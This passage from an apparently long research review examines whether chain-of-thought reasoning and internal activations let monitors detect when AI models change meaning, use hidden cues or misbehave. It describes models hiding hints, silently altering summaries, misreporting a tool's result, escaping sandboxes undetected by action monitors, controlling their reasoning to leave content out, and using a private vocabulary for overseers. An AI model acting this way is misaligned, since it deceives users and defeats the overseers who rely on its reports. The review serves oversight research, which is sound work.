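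They also generated many chains of thought for the same question. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 chains acknowledged it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B but below 50% for the two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference. This is good evidence that models sometimes leave out causes they could have mentioned. It is less useful to someone investigating a single run, who has only that run's chain of thought and can't look for a missing cause in others the model might have written.

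### Separate evidence for separate claims

METR's results suggest that reasoning can be unfaithful and still useful to a monitor. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa. They also distinguish both from visibility, which requires only that someone can see the reasoning, and from "localizability", the ability to find a compact mechanism inside the model that controls the behaviour.

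In the first study, a model looked for security flaws in programs. Changing the model's activations could change its verdicts, which is some evidence that the step described in its reasoning helped produce them. Three OpenAI models then judged each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They were given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but they matched the human label only 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time.

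In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside a piece of text could make a program write past its allotted memory. The judges unanimously accepted the claim, but human reviewers rejected it because all the functions involved stop at the first null character.

The second study used a supposed expert's endorsement of a wrong answer. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 cases into those where the endorsement had changed the answer and those where it had not. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, and seven attempts to locate the mechanism in the model failed. The monitor's success is therefore no evidence of whether the reasoning was faithful.

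The studies illustrate the argument but are weak evidence for it. The first does not establish that the reasoning was faithful, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Its judges also had to decide whether a technical analysis was correct, which is different from finding out how the model reached it. The argument is still sound without these studies. The muddled count of days could be entirely faithful and still be too confusing for a monitor to follow, and METR's story of the dream misstates where the answer came from but would make any reader suspicious.

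Li and colleagues acknowledge that newer monitor models would probably have judged the security analyses better, but that would improve monitorability without making the reasoning more faithful. They propose that anyone making a claim about a chain of thought should state which links they have tested: from the model to its reasoning, from the reasoning to the answer, and from the reasoning and answer to the monitor's verdict. Using reasoning to find semantic drift would need its own test, for example on runs where the point of change is already known.

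### What a reader sees when the question has changed

Suppose a user asks which of two drugs causes fewer side effects in people over 65, and the model answers for adults in general. Its chain of thought reads, "Drug A caused side effects in 12% of patients and drug B in 18%, so drug A causes fewer." Both figures match their sources, and the conclusion follows from them. A reader who has only this text sees a sound argument, because the model changed the question before writing the first sentence.

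A reader who also has the original question can notice that "people over 65" has become "patients", even if the change isn't mentioned in the reasoning. For this to work, the reasoning must restate the question or cite its evidence in enough detail. If the reasoning is only "Drug A is generally better tolerated", the reader has little to compare.

METR warns that written reasoning may be unfaithful when the behaviour is simple, such as taking protected characteristics into account when reviewing a job application. Misreading "suggest" as "do" is probably that simple too, so the reasoning may omit it, while a long calculation based on the misreading would appear in full.

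Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, examined a related change in summaries. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in each pair differed only in whether the claim agreed or conflicted with what models take to be true. A summary should report the claim in both cases. They call a summary "faithful" if it does so or adds a clearly separate disclaimer.

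With a plain request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized 66.7% of the documents that conflicted with its views. When the prompt asked it to reason first, it faithfully summarized only 10.3%. Reasoning also lowered its score to 42.4% for claims it agreed with, so disagreement alone doesn't explain the low figure. The model often described the documents as parody or thought experiments.

The reasoning differed among the three models whose chains of thought Zahraei and colleagues classified:

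- **Claude Sonnet 4.6** argued in 65.1% of cases that the source was misinformation and then declined to report its claim.
- **GPT-4o**, when it failed, mostly discussed the structure or style of the summary and never mentioned that it was changing the claim.
- **DeepSeek-V3** reasoned neutrally and reported the claim unchanged in 81.3% of cases.

Zahraei and colleagues consider Claude's pattern the most dangerous in practice because it looks responsible, but GPT-4o's pattern seems to make drift harder to detect. Someone who knows that the task was to summarise can see from Claude's reasoning that the model has started judging the source instead. GPT-4o's reasoning contains no such sign, so they would have to compare the summary with the source to find the change.

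Their failure rates also include refusals, which are easy to tell apart from summaries. On documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, Claude refused the plain request 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. The open-weight model Tulu 3 70B reversed it 46.9% of the time, up from 6.2% before it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

### Reasoning across a handoff

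In a multi-stage system, much of what influences a model comes from tools and earlier stages. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source of an influence affects what the model's reasoning records. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The user's political leaning appears either in their message or in a tool result, and either as a plain statement or in raw material such as emails. When an answer matched the leaning, the researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor it.

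All 15 open-weight models stated their decision to match the user's leaning less often when the information came from a tool than when the same wording appeared in the user's message. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the leaning. The share of answers that matched the leaning with no stated decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results. An instruction to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models but widened it for four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning disclosed less about information in the user's message.

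Some of these answers may have matched the leaning by chance, since each question had only two sides and between 43% and 58% of answers took the user's side. The researchers required that the model take no firm side without the information, but the information still may not have caused its later choice. If tool results influence fewer answers, more of the matches will be coincidences, with no influence to report, and the true gap in faithfulness will be smaller.

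Even a faithful chain of thought may not reach the next stage, which often receives only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it did so in neither. A later stage that received only the answers would have had no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of cases. Saving the reasoning with the trace would let an investigator find an acknowledgement of the hint in most of these cases.

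### When the displayed reasoning is a summary

For many hosted models, customers can save only a summary of the reasoning. Li and colleagues warn that summarising can remove hedges, changes of direction and self-corrections, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The muddled count of days might be summarised as "The model counted four days from 28 February to 3 March", which leaves out that it nearly answered five.

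*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the full reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the displayed summaries, and that the answer appeared before its derivation in 9 of 18 mathematics traces. If a summary gives only the derivation, a reader will assume the derivation came first.

A summary also makes the tests harder to run and interpret. Customers who receive only a summary can't cut or corrupt the reasoning itself. They can still plant a hint, but if the summary doesn't mention it, either the model or the summariser may have left it out. In the Redwood Research rerun, the newest GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely acknowledged them, but the judge had only summaries of their reasoning, so the omissions could have come from either the models or the summariser.

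The same uncertainty would apply to an agent that deleted emails without permission. If the displayed reasoning never mentioned approval, the model might not have considered it, might have considered it without writing it down, or might have mentioned it in a sentence that the summariser dropped. Someone with the raw text could at least check whether the summariser dropped such a sentence.

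## How much a monitor can learn from written reasoning

A monitor can learn a lot from a chain of thought that isn't fully faithful. In METR's experiment with clues, models did not reliably acknowledge a clue, but a separate model that read their reasoning could nearly always tell when they had used one. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell what a system is doing from its observable reasoning, actions and outputs, though the recent debate is mostly about reasoning.

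Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for reading a model's written reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They came from AISI, universities and rival companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A language model produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed series of layers, so it can take only so many steps in a row before it has to write something. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back later. They argue that someone who reads the text on a hard enough task therefore sees part of the computation. Serious misbehaviour often takes planning that needs these written steps, so signs of it should appear in the text too.

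Korbak and colleagues expect monitoring of written reasoning to miss some misbehaviour, and they recommend using it alongside other safety methods. They also warn that monitorability may be fragile and advise developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

### Five conditions

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) divide the case for monitorability into five conditions and ask developers to publish an indicator for each.

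| Condition | How it can fail | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning exists, and complex tasks need it | The model reasons in its activations instead | Raw reasoning and design details, to qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | The language becomes compressed or strange | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It is faithful | The model writes a justification for an answer it already had | Scores on several kinds of faithfulness test |
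| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is weak, or a rationalisation misleads it | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes |
| Reading it works better than watching actions alone | The reasoning is too poor to help, or action monitors improve | Results with actions only, reasoning only, and both |

They chose these indicators from 21 candidates. One author scored the candidates for qualities such as informativeness and ease of reporting, so the selection depends partly on judgement. They then audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of the three reports every indicator, but each indicator has been reported by at least one company.

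Davies and Bearman treat the conditions as a chain, so if one fails, the later ones no longer matter. METR's result suggests this is too strict, because its monitor succeeded using reasoning that often failed a strict test of faithfulness. Most of the conditions hold to a degree, so it is more useful to ask how far each one holds than whether it holds.

### Do hard tasks still need written steps?

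The argument from hard tasks weakens as models learn to do more without writing. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve with no written steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

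OpenAI's study of November 2026 looked for the causes. It found that models reason better without a chain of thought when the base model, the network before any later training, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Developers normally lower perplexity as they improve a model, so the loss of written steps is a side effect of general progress. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the same correlation and asks every leading company to publish its own figures. OpenAI found that some architectural changes have the same effect. The press has reported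 that Astra has a "looped" design, which lets a model do more reasoning internally.

OpenAI had already warned about Astra when it released the model in September. Its documentation, quoted by The Stack, describes "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability from earlier models. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, so a model that wrote less would also score worse. Lower scores at equal length suggest that brevity isn't the whole explanation. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon more mildly, as "more challenging" to monitor than past models but still legible and informative.

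A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its steps when allowed to, which is why OpenAI calls the ability to work without written reasoning an imperfect proxy for monitorability. But the original argument for monitoring written reasoning was that the model had no other way to do the work, and this is no longer true for a growing range of problems.

### Can a person read the text?

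Training usually rewards a model for its final answer, which does little to keep its reasoning in ordinary language. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 models. Three of them (R1, R1-Zero and QwQ) often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent text for the answer, so someone who read only the answer would have seen no sign of the problem.

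It is uncertain how common illegible reasoning is. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports the results of rerunning the same code on R1 through a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no example scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original experiment. Some of the illegible text may therefore have come from the way one company ran the model. An evaluator who finds one copy of a model legible should be careful about assuming that another copy is too.

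An ordinary word with a private meaning is easier to miss than garbled text. The Decoder describes a 2025 study of safety training in which the models' reasoning used words such as "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" far more often than ordinary web text does. A few of the unusual terms had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers", for example, often stood for human overseers. But "illusions" and "overshadow" changed meaning from one passage to another and often appeared in cryptic phrases such as "disclaim illusions".

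Bronson Schoen, the study's lead author, discussed this vocabulary in a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. The vocabulary grows sharply while developers train a model for capability, and faster on plain science questions than on tasks related to alignment. A model has little to hide when it answers a science question, so the words are probably not a code designed to mislead anyone. They also never settle into fixed meanings, so an evaluator can't compile a glossary once and reuse it.

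This is semantic drift in the linguist's sense, a change in what words mean. It happens inside the record that an investigator would consult to find where a text's meaning changed. Embedding and entailment models would probably misread these passages too, because they learned from ordinary usage.

People disagree about what the odd language is. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, one participant cites a phrase by OpenAI's model o3, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The participant argues that efficient shorthand would hardly repeat a word, so the phrase looks more like a style that drifted because nothing rewarded the model for writing as people do. The discussion also compares the language to illegible personal notes. The difference matters in practice because a reader can learn someone's shorthand, but there may be nothing to learn in a style that merely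 drifted.

OpenAI studied written reasoning in which a model speculates at length about how it is being tested or rewarded. OpenAI reports that by the end of capability training, this reasoning had become so elaborate in some scenarios that its researchers struggled to answer even simple questions, such as whether the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation.

Davies and Bearman propose a legibility score in which a language model rates each chain of thought from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Researchers first calibrate the model's ratings against people's, because a model may follow text that a human reader can't. Davies and Bearman describe strange language as a failure that anyone can see on inspection. That is true of o3's phrase, but a familiar word can change meaning without looking strange. If a model had come to use "review" to mean "delete after a quick look",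 the sentence "I will review the old emails" would still score 4.

Another option is to translate the reasoning. In a recent report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Such a translation adds another stage of processing, and readers who can't follow the original have to trust it.

### Can the model control the text?

Checking Davies and Bearman's condition of faithfulness requires several kinds of test, because planted hints, altered reasoning and rewording each expose a different failure. They also recommend tracking controllability, a model's ability to shape its written reasoning on request. A model would need this ability to hide its aims, and much of the research on monitoring is meant to guard against such concealment.

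In March 2026, reasoning models had only a weak ability to control their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested thirteen models on more than 13,000 ordinary problems paired with instructions about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain keywords. The models' compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Telling them they were being monitored raised the rates only slightly.

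These scores depend partly on how hard the researchers tried to elicit control. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) cites later work in which a little extra training, or stronger prompts with examples, raised the measured control. Results also vary among newer models. Davies and Bearman write that OpenAI found substantially more control in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessors, that Anthropic reported a slight increase for Claude Mythos 5.1, and that Google DeepMind found no increase for Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for the length of the reasoning.

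OpenAI's two studies seem to conflict on how control is affected by reinforcement learning, the training that rewards a model for good results. In the March study, one open-weight model's control fell by more than a factor of ten during this training. In November, OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning can increase control, as can training on text that other models wrote. Both findings can be right, since the March model trained only on mathematics and the effect may depend on what the training rewards.

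AISI tested whether models could leave particular content out of their reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than older ones, but they still struggled to keep it up when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网 notes, the models were explicitly instructed to do this, and AISI gives no figure for how often they would do it in ordinary use. According to *The First Few Tokens Matter*, it is also an open question whether more control makes a model harder to monitor.

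### What the reasoning adds to the prompt

Even readable reasoning may tell a monitor nothing new. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, measure what it adds. With X for the prompt, Z for the reasoning and O for the output, the reasoning adds

I(Z;O|X) = H(O|X) − H(O|X,Z)

H is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the output. Suppose an agent given a certain prompt deletes emails in 30% of runs and asks for approval in the other 70%. An observer who knows these rates but has seen only the prompt has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about what the agent will do. If reading the reasoning lets the observer predict the outcome with 95% confidence, 0.29 bits remain. The reasoning has provided 0.59 bits of information, and the observer's predictions have improved from 70% correct to 95%.

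Jia and colleagues measure completeness in the opposite direction, by how much the prompt adds for someone who has already read the reasoning.

A monitor usually wants to know about one property of the output, Y, such as whether the agent acted without approval. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can't raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by more than

√(2 × I(Z;Y|X))

This limit is loose. In the email example, deletion is the property of interest, so the information is again 0.59 bits, or 0.41 in the natural-logarithm units the formula uses. The limit is about 90 percentage points, but the actual gain is 25. The result is most useful when the information is zero, because it then shows that the reasoning can't help anyone detect the property.

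Reasoning can also say plenty about the output without touching the property in question. The information divides into two parts:

I(Z;O|X) = I(Z;Y|X) + I(Z;O|X,Y)

The last term measures how much information the reasoning gives about everything else in the output. In the experiment by Zahraei and colleagues, GPT-4o's reasoning was often about the structure and style of a summary, while the summary misreported the source's claim. Such reasoning might predict the number of paragraphs well without indicating that the claim had changed. For this reason, Anwar and colleagues conclude that a positive I(Z;O|X) is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring to benefit from the reasoning. A task can therefore require written reasoning and still be hard to monitor.

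The measure is zero for mistakes that a model makes every time. Suppose an agent always reads "suggest which emails to delete" as an order to delete them. The prompt alone then determines the outcome, so I(Z;O|X) is zero, even if the reasoning includes the sentence "the user wants these deleted". The measure assumes an ideal observer who already knows how the model responds to each prompt. A real person doesn't know this and would learn a great deal from that sentence.

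### From an ideal monitor to a real one

Anwar and colleagues' ideal monitor knows exactly how likely the model is to produce each output after a given piece of reasoning, and it judges every output correctly. A real monitor has to estimate both, and they show that its accuracy can differ from the ideal by at most

√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the reasoning. For example, a monitor that reads "disclaim illusions" may be unable to predict whether a deletion will follow. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor judges an output once it knows what the output is. For example, the monitor may correctly predict the deletion but accept the agent's argument that old promotional mail needs no approval.

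A monitor will have a smaller information gap if it is more familiar with the model, perhaps after training on examples of the model's reasoning and outputs. Its elicitation error will be smaller if it is more capable, or has more time and a clearer question. Anwar and colleagues expect the elicitation error to be larger than the information gap for current models. Several known failures are consistent with this, including cases where plausible rationalisations distracted the monitor.

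Using a copy of the model as its own monitor removes the information gap, since the copy can predict what the model would do next. This is a natural remedy for private vocabulary, but it has a weakness with accidental changes of meaning, because a model that reads "may cause" as "causes" while writing a summary could easily do so again while checking it.

*Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it clears. METR's monitor, which caught 99.3% of the runs with clues and cleared 96.2% of the others, would score about 0.96. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. However, the score doesn't account for how rare the bad cases are. The monitor in the earlier example of 1,000 handoffs would still score 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9), even though most of its alarms were false.

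The remaining condition is that reading the reasoning works better than watching actions alone, which *Monitoring Monitorability* found to be true in practical settings. OpenAI has also said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face if it had been running.

For its latest figures, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program can do) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of the model's runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the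 most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards off.

The monitor in this experiment never saw the chains of thought, so the result isn't evidence against reading them, although it is sometimes taken as such. If anything, it strengthens the case for reading them, since a monitor can now learn less from actions alone. The experiment doesn't show how many of the escapes a monitor would have caught by reading the reasoning.

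### Training models to be easier to monitor

Taylor and colleagues report that some of the properties behind monitorability are weakening faster than AISI had expected, and AISI found no evidence in its tests that the trend will reverse by itself. A developer might still reverse it deliberately, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to try.

The obvious method would reward a model whenever a monitor reads its reasoning correctly. Earlier attempts brought only small and inconsistent gains, and they require someone to decide in advance what the monitor should look for. Anwar and colleagues reward the information that the reasoning carries about the output instead. For each prompt, the model produces several chains of thought, each with an output, and each pair earns

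reward = (1/length of output) × [log P(output | its own reasoning) − log(average of P(output | each reasoning))]

Suppose one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three other chains of thought for the same prompt. The average is 0.3, so the bracket is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four, the bracket would be zero, because the reasoning wouldn't help predict the output. The training concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, so that a few very informative ones can't raise the average by themselves.

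A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code, such as starting its reasoning with "well" whenever it was about to delete something. To discourage this, the training penalises changes in which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. If the model used to keep emails after writing "I will keep these emails", it is penalised for deleting them after writing the same words. But changes are measured from the start of this training, so the penalty wouldn't remove a private meaning the model already had.

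In one test, Anwar and colleagues first trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to keep its reasoning short. Another language model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning how much of the necessary reasoning it contained. The monitorability score is the square root of the product of these two ratings. Shortening the reasoning lowered the score, and the new training reversed part of that drop while keeping most of the reduction in length.

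| Questions | Score before shortening | After shortening | Loss recovered | Saving in length kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| General exams | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The paper's summary says that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability, which overstates the result for the last two rows. The losses were also small, at most about 0.3 on a four-point scale, and the scores depend on a single model's judgement. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares three other ways of training for monitorability. It guards better against reasoning that merely suits one judge, because it tests its models with three monitors that were not used as judges during reinforcement learning.

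A second test gives stronger evidence. Anwar and colleagues started with a small model whose reasoning had stopped revealing when its code only appeared to work. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 1.4% of the faulty programs before the new training and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. When the model was instead trained only to write more, until its reasoning was about as long as after the new training, the monitor caught 3.9%. With a version of the new training that left out the penalty on changed meanings, the monitor caught 54.5% of the faulty programs but raised false alarms on 20.1% of the others.

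The monitor still missed more than 60% of the faults, so this is a partial fix. The experiments also used models much smaller than Astra or Mythos, but they show that declining monitorability is not an inevitable result of making models more capable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a shorter account of the same work, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that the training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded.

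### Mistakes rather than misconduct

Most of these tests concern misconduct rather than accidental changes of meaning. Korbak and colleagues want to find "the intent to misbehave", and AISI's sandbox test concerns escapes. According to Astra's documentation, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, its tests measure how far the reasoning contains "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior". When a model drops a hedge by accident, there is no such intent or incriminating information for a monitor to find. AISI includes mistakes in its definition of what effective monitoring should detect, but a monitor that scores well at catching sabotage may never have been tested on an accidental change such as a weakened "must".

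Illegible reasoning obstructs a search for a misread instruction as much as a search for a plot. The information measure also applies to changes of meaning, because Y can be any property of the output, including whether a summary keeps the manager's hedge. Controllability matters much less, because a model that hasn't detected its change of meaning has no reason to keep it out of its text.

Of these arguments, the one from hard tasks applies least well to changes of meaning, because misreading "suggest" as "delete" takes no calculation and could already be missing from the written reasoning of older models. The growth from 6 minutes to 40 therefore matters mainly for errors in the middle of long work, such as a wrong unit in a conversion that a model would once have written out and can now do silently.

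A monitor also needs the user's original request. Anwar and colleagues define the property Y using only the output and the prompt the model received. If compaction has removed an order to wait for approval from that prompt, even their ideal monitor would find nothing wrong when the model acts without approval.

Training for informative reasoning has a similar limit, because it rewards reasoning that predicts the output, whether or not the output is true to its source. Suppose a source says that a drug may cause drowsiness, and the summary says that it does. The reasoning "The summary will say that the drug causes drowsiness" would earn a high reward because it predicts the output perfectly. That sentence would still be useful to a monitor that also had the source.

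Such a monitor could also compare the source with the summary directly. For accidental drift, the fifth condition must therefore require that the reasoning reveal more than a comparison of the texts does, not just more than the actions alone. To test this, a researcher could plant known changes at one stage, have one monitor compare its input and output, give a second monitor the reasoning as well, and count the extra changes the second one finds. None of the tests above did this. The second monitor might find few extra changes where a number or a name changes, since the texts already show it. It might find more where an instruction is ambiguous and the reasoning records which interpretation the model chose.

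## Reading meaning from a model's internal activations

A change of meaning can happen within one model call without appearing in any text, as when an agent misreads "suggest which emails to delete" as an order to delete them. Each layer of the model updates the activations for every token, and these activations may show how the model interpreted the request.

Anthropic found a similar misreading in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports signs of Russian in the model's activations well before it replied. In one case the user had mentioned vodka, but the signs began before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The model was apparently treating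 the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found foreign prompts that had been translated into English but were still paired with answers in the original language.

### Likely next words at each layer

A language model's last step turns the state of its final layer into a probability for every token it could write next. The logit lens, a method from 2020, applies this step to an earlier layer:

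probabilities at layer l = softmax(U hₗ)

Here hₗ is the list of numbers after layer l, U is the table the model uses to score possible tokens, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The observer gets a ranked list of words for each layer and can see where one candidate replaces another.

Researchers can measure how often such a method is wrong by testing it on models with a known secret. In one test, they trained models to help a user guess a word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best earlier method for reading the word from inside the model, based on the logit lens, succeeded in only 4% of cases. A similar method reached 52% on a test with hidden instructions. Even a correct list of words can miss a change of meaning, because "delete" could rank first whether or not the model was going to ask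 for approval.

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, averages many measurements of how small changes in one layer's numbers affect the numbers in later layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version in *Circuits Updates* that discards the noisiest measurements. They report that it reveals intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably, but present the work as preliminary.

### Classifiers trained on activations

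Someone who knows what to look for can train a probe, a small classifier that answers one question about an activation. For example, a researcher could collect activations from requests that require approval and requests that don't. With h for an activation, the probe computes

P(approval required) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training finds the values of w and b that best separate the two groups, and testing the probe on new examples measures how often it is wrong. The calculation takes little enough compute to run continuously. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model is earning a high score by cheating.

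As the experiment with reversed questions showed, activations can also partly reveal an influence before the model writes any reasoning.

Probes do much worse on some information. In a test cited by Karvonen and colleagues, they identified planted facts about invented people only 25% of the time. A high score can also mislead. If most of the requests that required approval were long, the probe might have learned to detect length. A probe might also detect information that the model has computed but doesn't use, so its success doesn't show what produced the output.

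### Tracing an intermediate step

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers can change it and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) did this with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Claude Haiku 3.5 answered "Austin", which would normally take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain how the researchers looked for the step in the middle:

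1. They trained a replacement model that imitates the original but splits its computation into "features", which often correspond to recognisable concepts.
2. They drew an attribution graph, which shows how features contribute to one another and to the answer. It showed a Texas feature becoming active before the answer.
3. They suppressed that feature in the original model and inserted one related to California. The model answered "Sacramento".

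The third step provides strong evidence, because a prediction from a mistaken graph would probably have failed. But the features come from the replacement model and may not match the original model's parts. One successful swap also isn't enough to estimate an error rate. Each graph takes a lot of human work, so this method is better suited to investigating a single suspicious answer than to routine monitoring.

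### Descriptions in plain language

According to *LatentQA*, probes typically return only a number or a single token. Newer tools return sentences. One of them, the Activation Oracle, is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues make one from a copy of the model they want to study. They run the original on a text, record its activations and insert them into the copy as it reads a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They train the copy on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about the original's instructions and the words before or after the recorded activations.

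The researchers then asked about information that they or others had planted in a model and that its prompt did not state openly.

| Planted information | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word in a guessing game | 21% | 4% for the best earlier internal method |
| Hidden instruction in coded text | 59% | 52% for the best earlier internal method |
| Facts about invented people, three open-weight models | About 14% | About 5% for an untrained copy |

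In the last test, the oracle received activations from a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and had to name her favourite food. With Claude Haiku 3.5, it was correct 35% of the time. Some errors may come from the activations rather than the oracle. The open-weight models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so they may not have stored the facts in a form that was easy to read. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracle often answers when its confidence is low, without indicating this.

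A correct answer from an activation oracle doesn't always show how the model understood its input. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, as any reader could. A missing answer is also inconclusive, because fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) discusses.

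The tool that found the signs of Russian works without a question. It is a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two models. One turns an activation h into a short description, and the other uses only the description to produce an estimate ĥ of the activation. Anthropic considers a description good if the estimate is accurate, so training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as

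variance explained = 1 − (average error ÷ average error from always guessing the mean activation)

Their tools reached 0.6–0.8, so the descriptions failed to convey 20–40% of the variation between activations.

The descriptions also contained many false claims about the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the passage didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions mainly for themes. The unreliability of details is a serious limitation for detecting semantic drift, which is often a change in a detail, such as a different number or a missing "may".

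### When the activations and the text differ

In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which misrepresented what the tool had returned.

Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and used that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this explanation, showing that both answers influenced the output but the model's own had more weight. References to deception appeared only at the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret them as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

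The researchers ran a larger comparison to measure how often the model recognised that it was being tested. They described the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description indicated such awareness. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model's text never mentioned being tested.

A single false description is enough to flag a transcript, so these rates need a baseline. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be wrongly flagged. The researchers flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. When they made test prompts more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations they edited, which supports the measure.

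In one evaluation, a model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. Its writing showed awareness of being tested more often than descriptions of its activations did. The random sample of tokens chosen for description probably missed the short passages where the model wrote about being tested, but descriptions of tokens right beside those passages showed no awareness either. A monitor that read activations instead of written reasoning would therefore lose some evidence.

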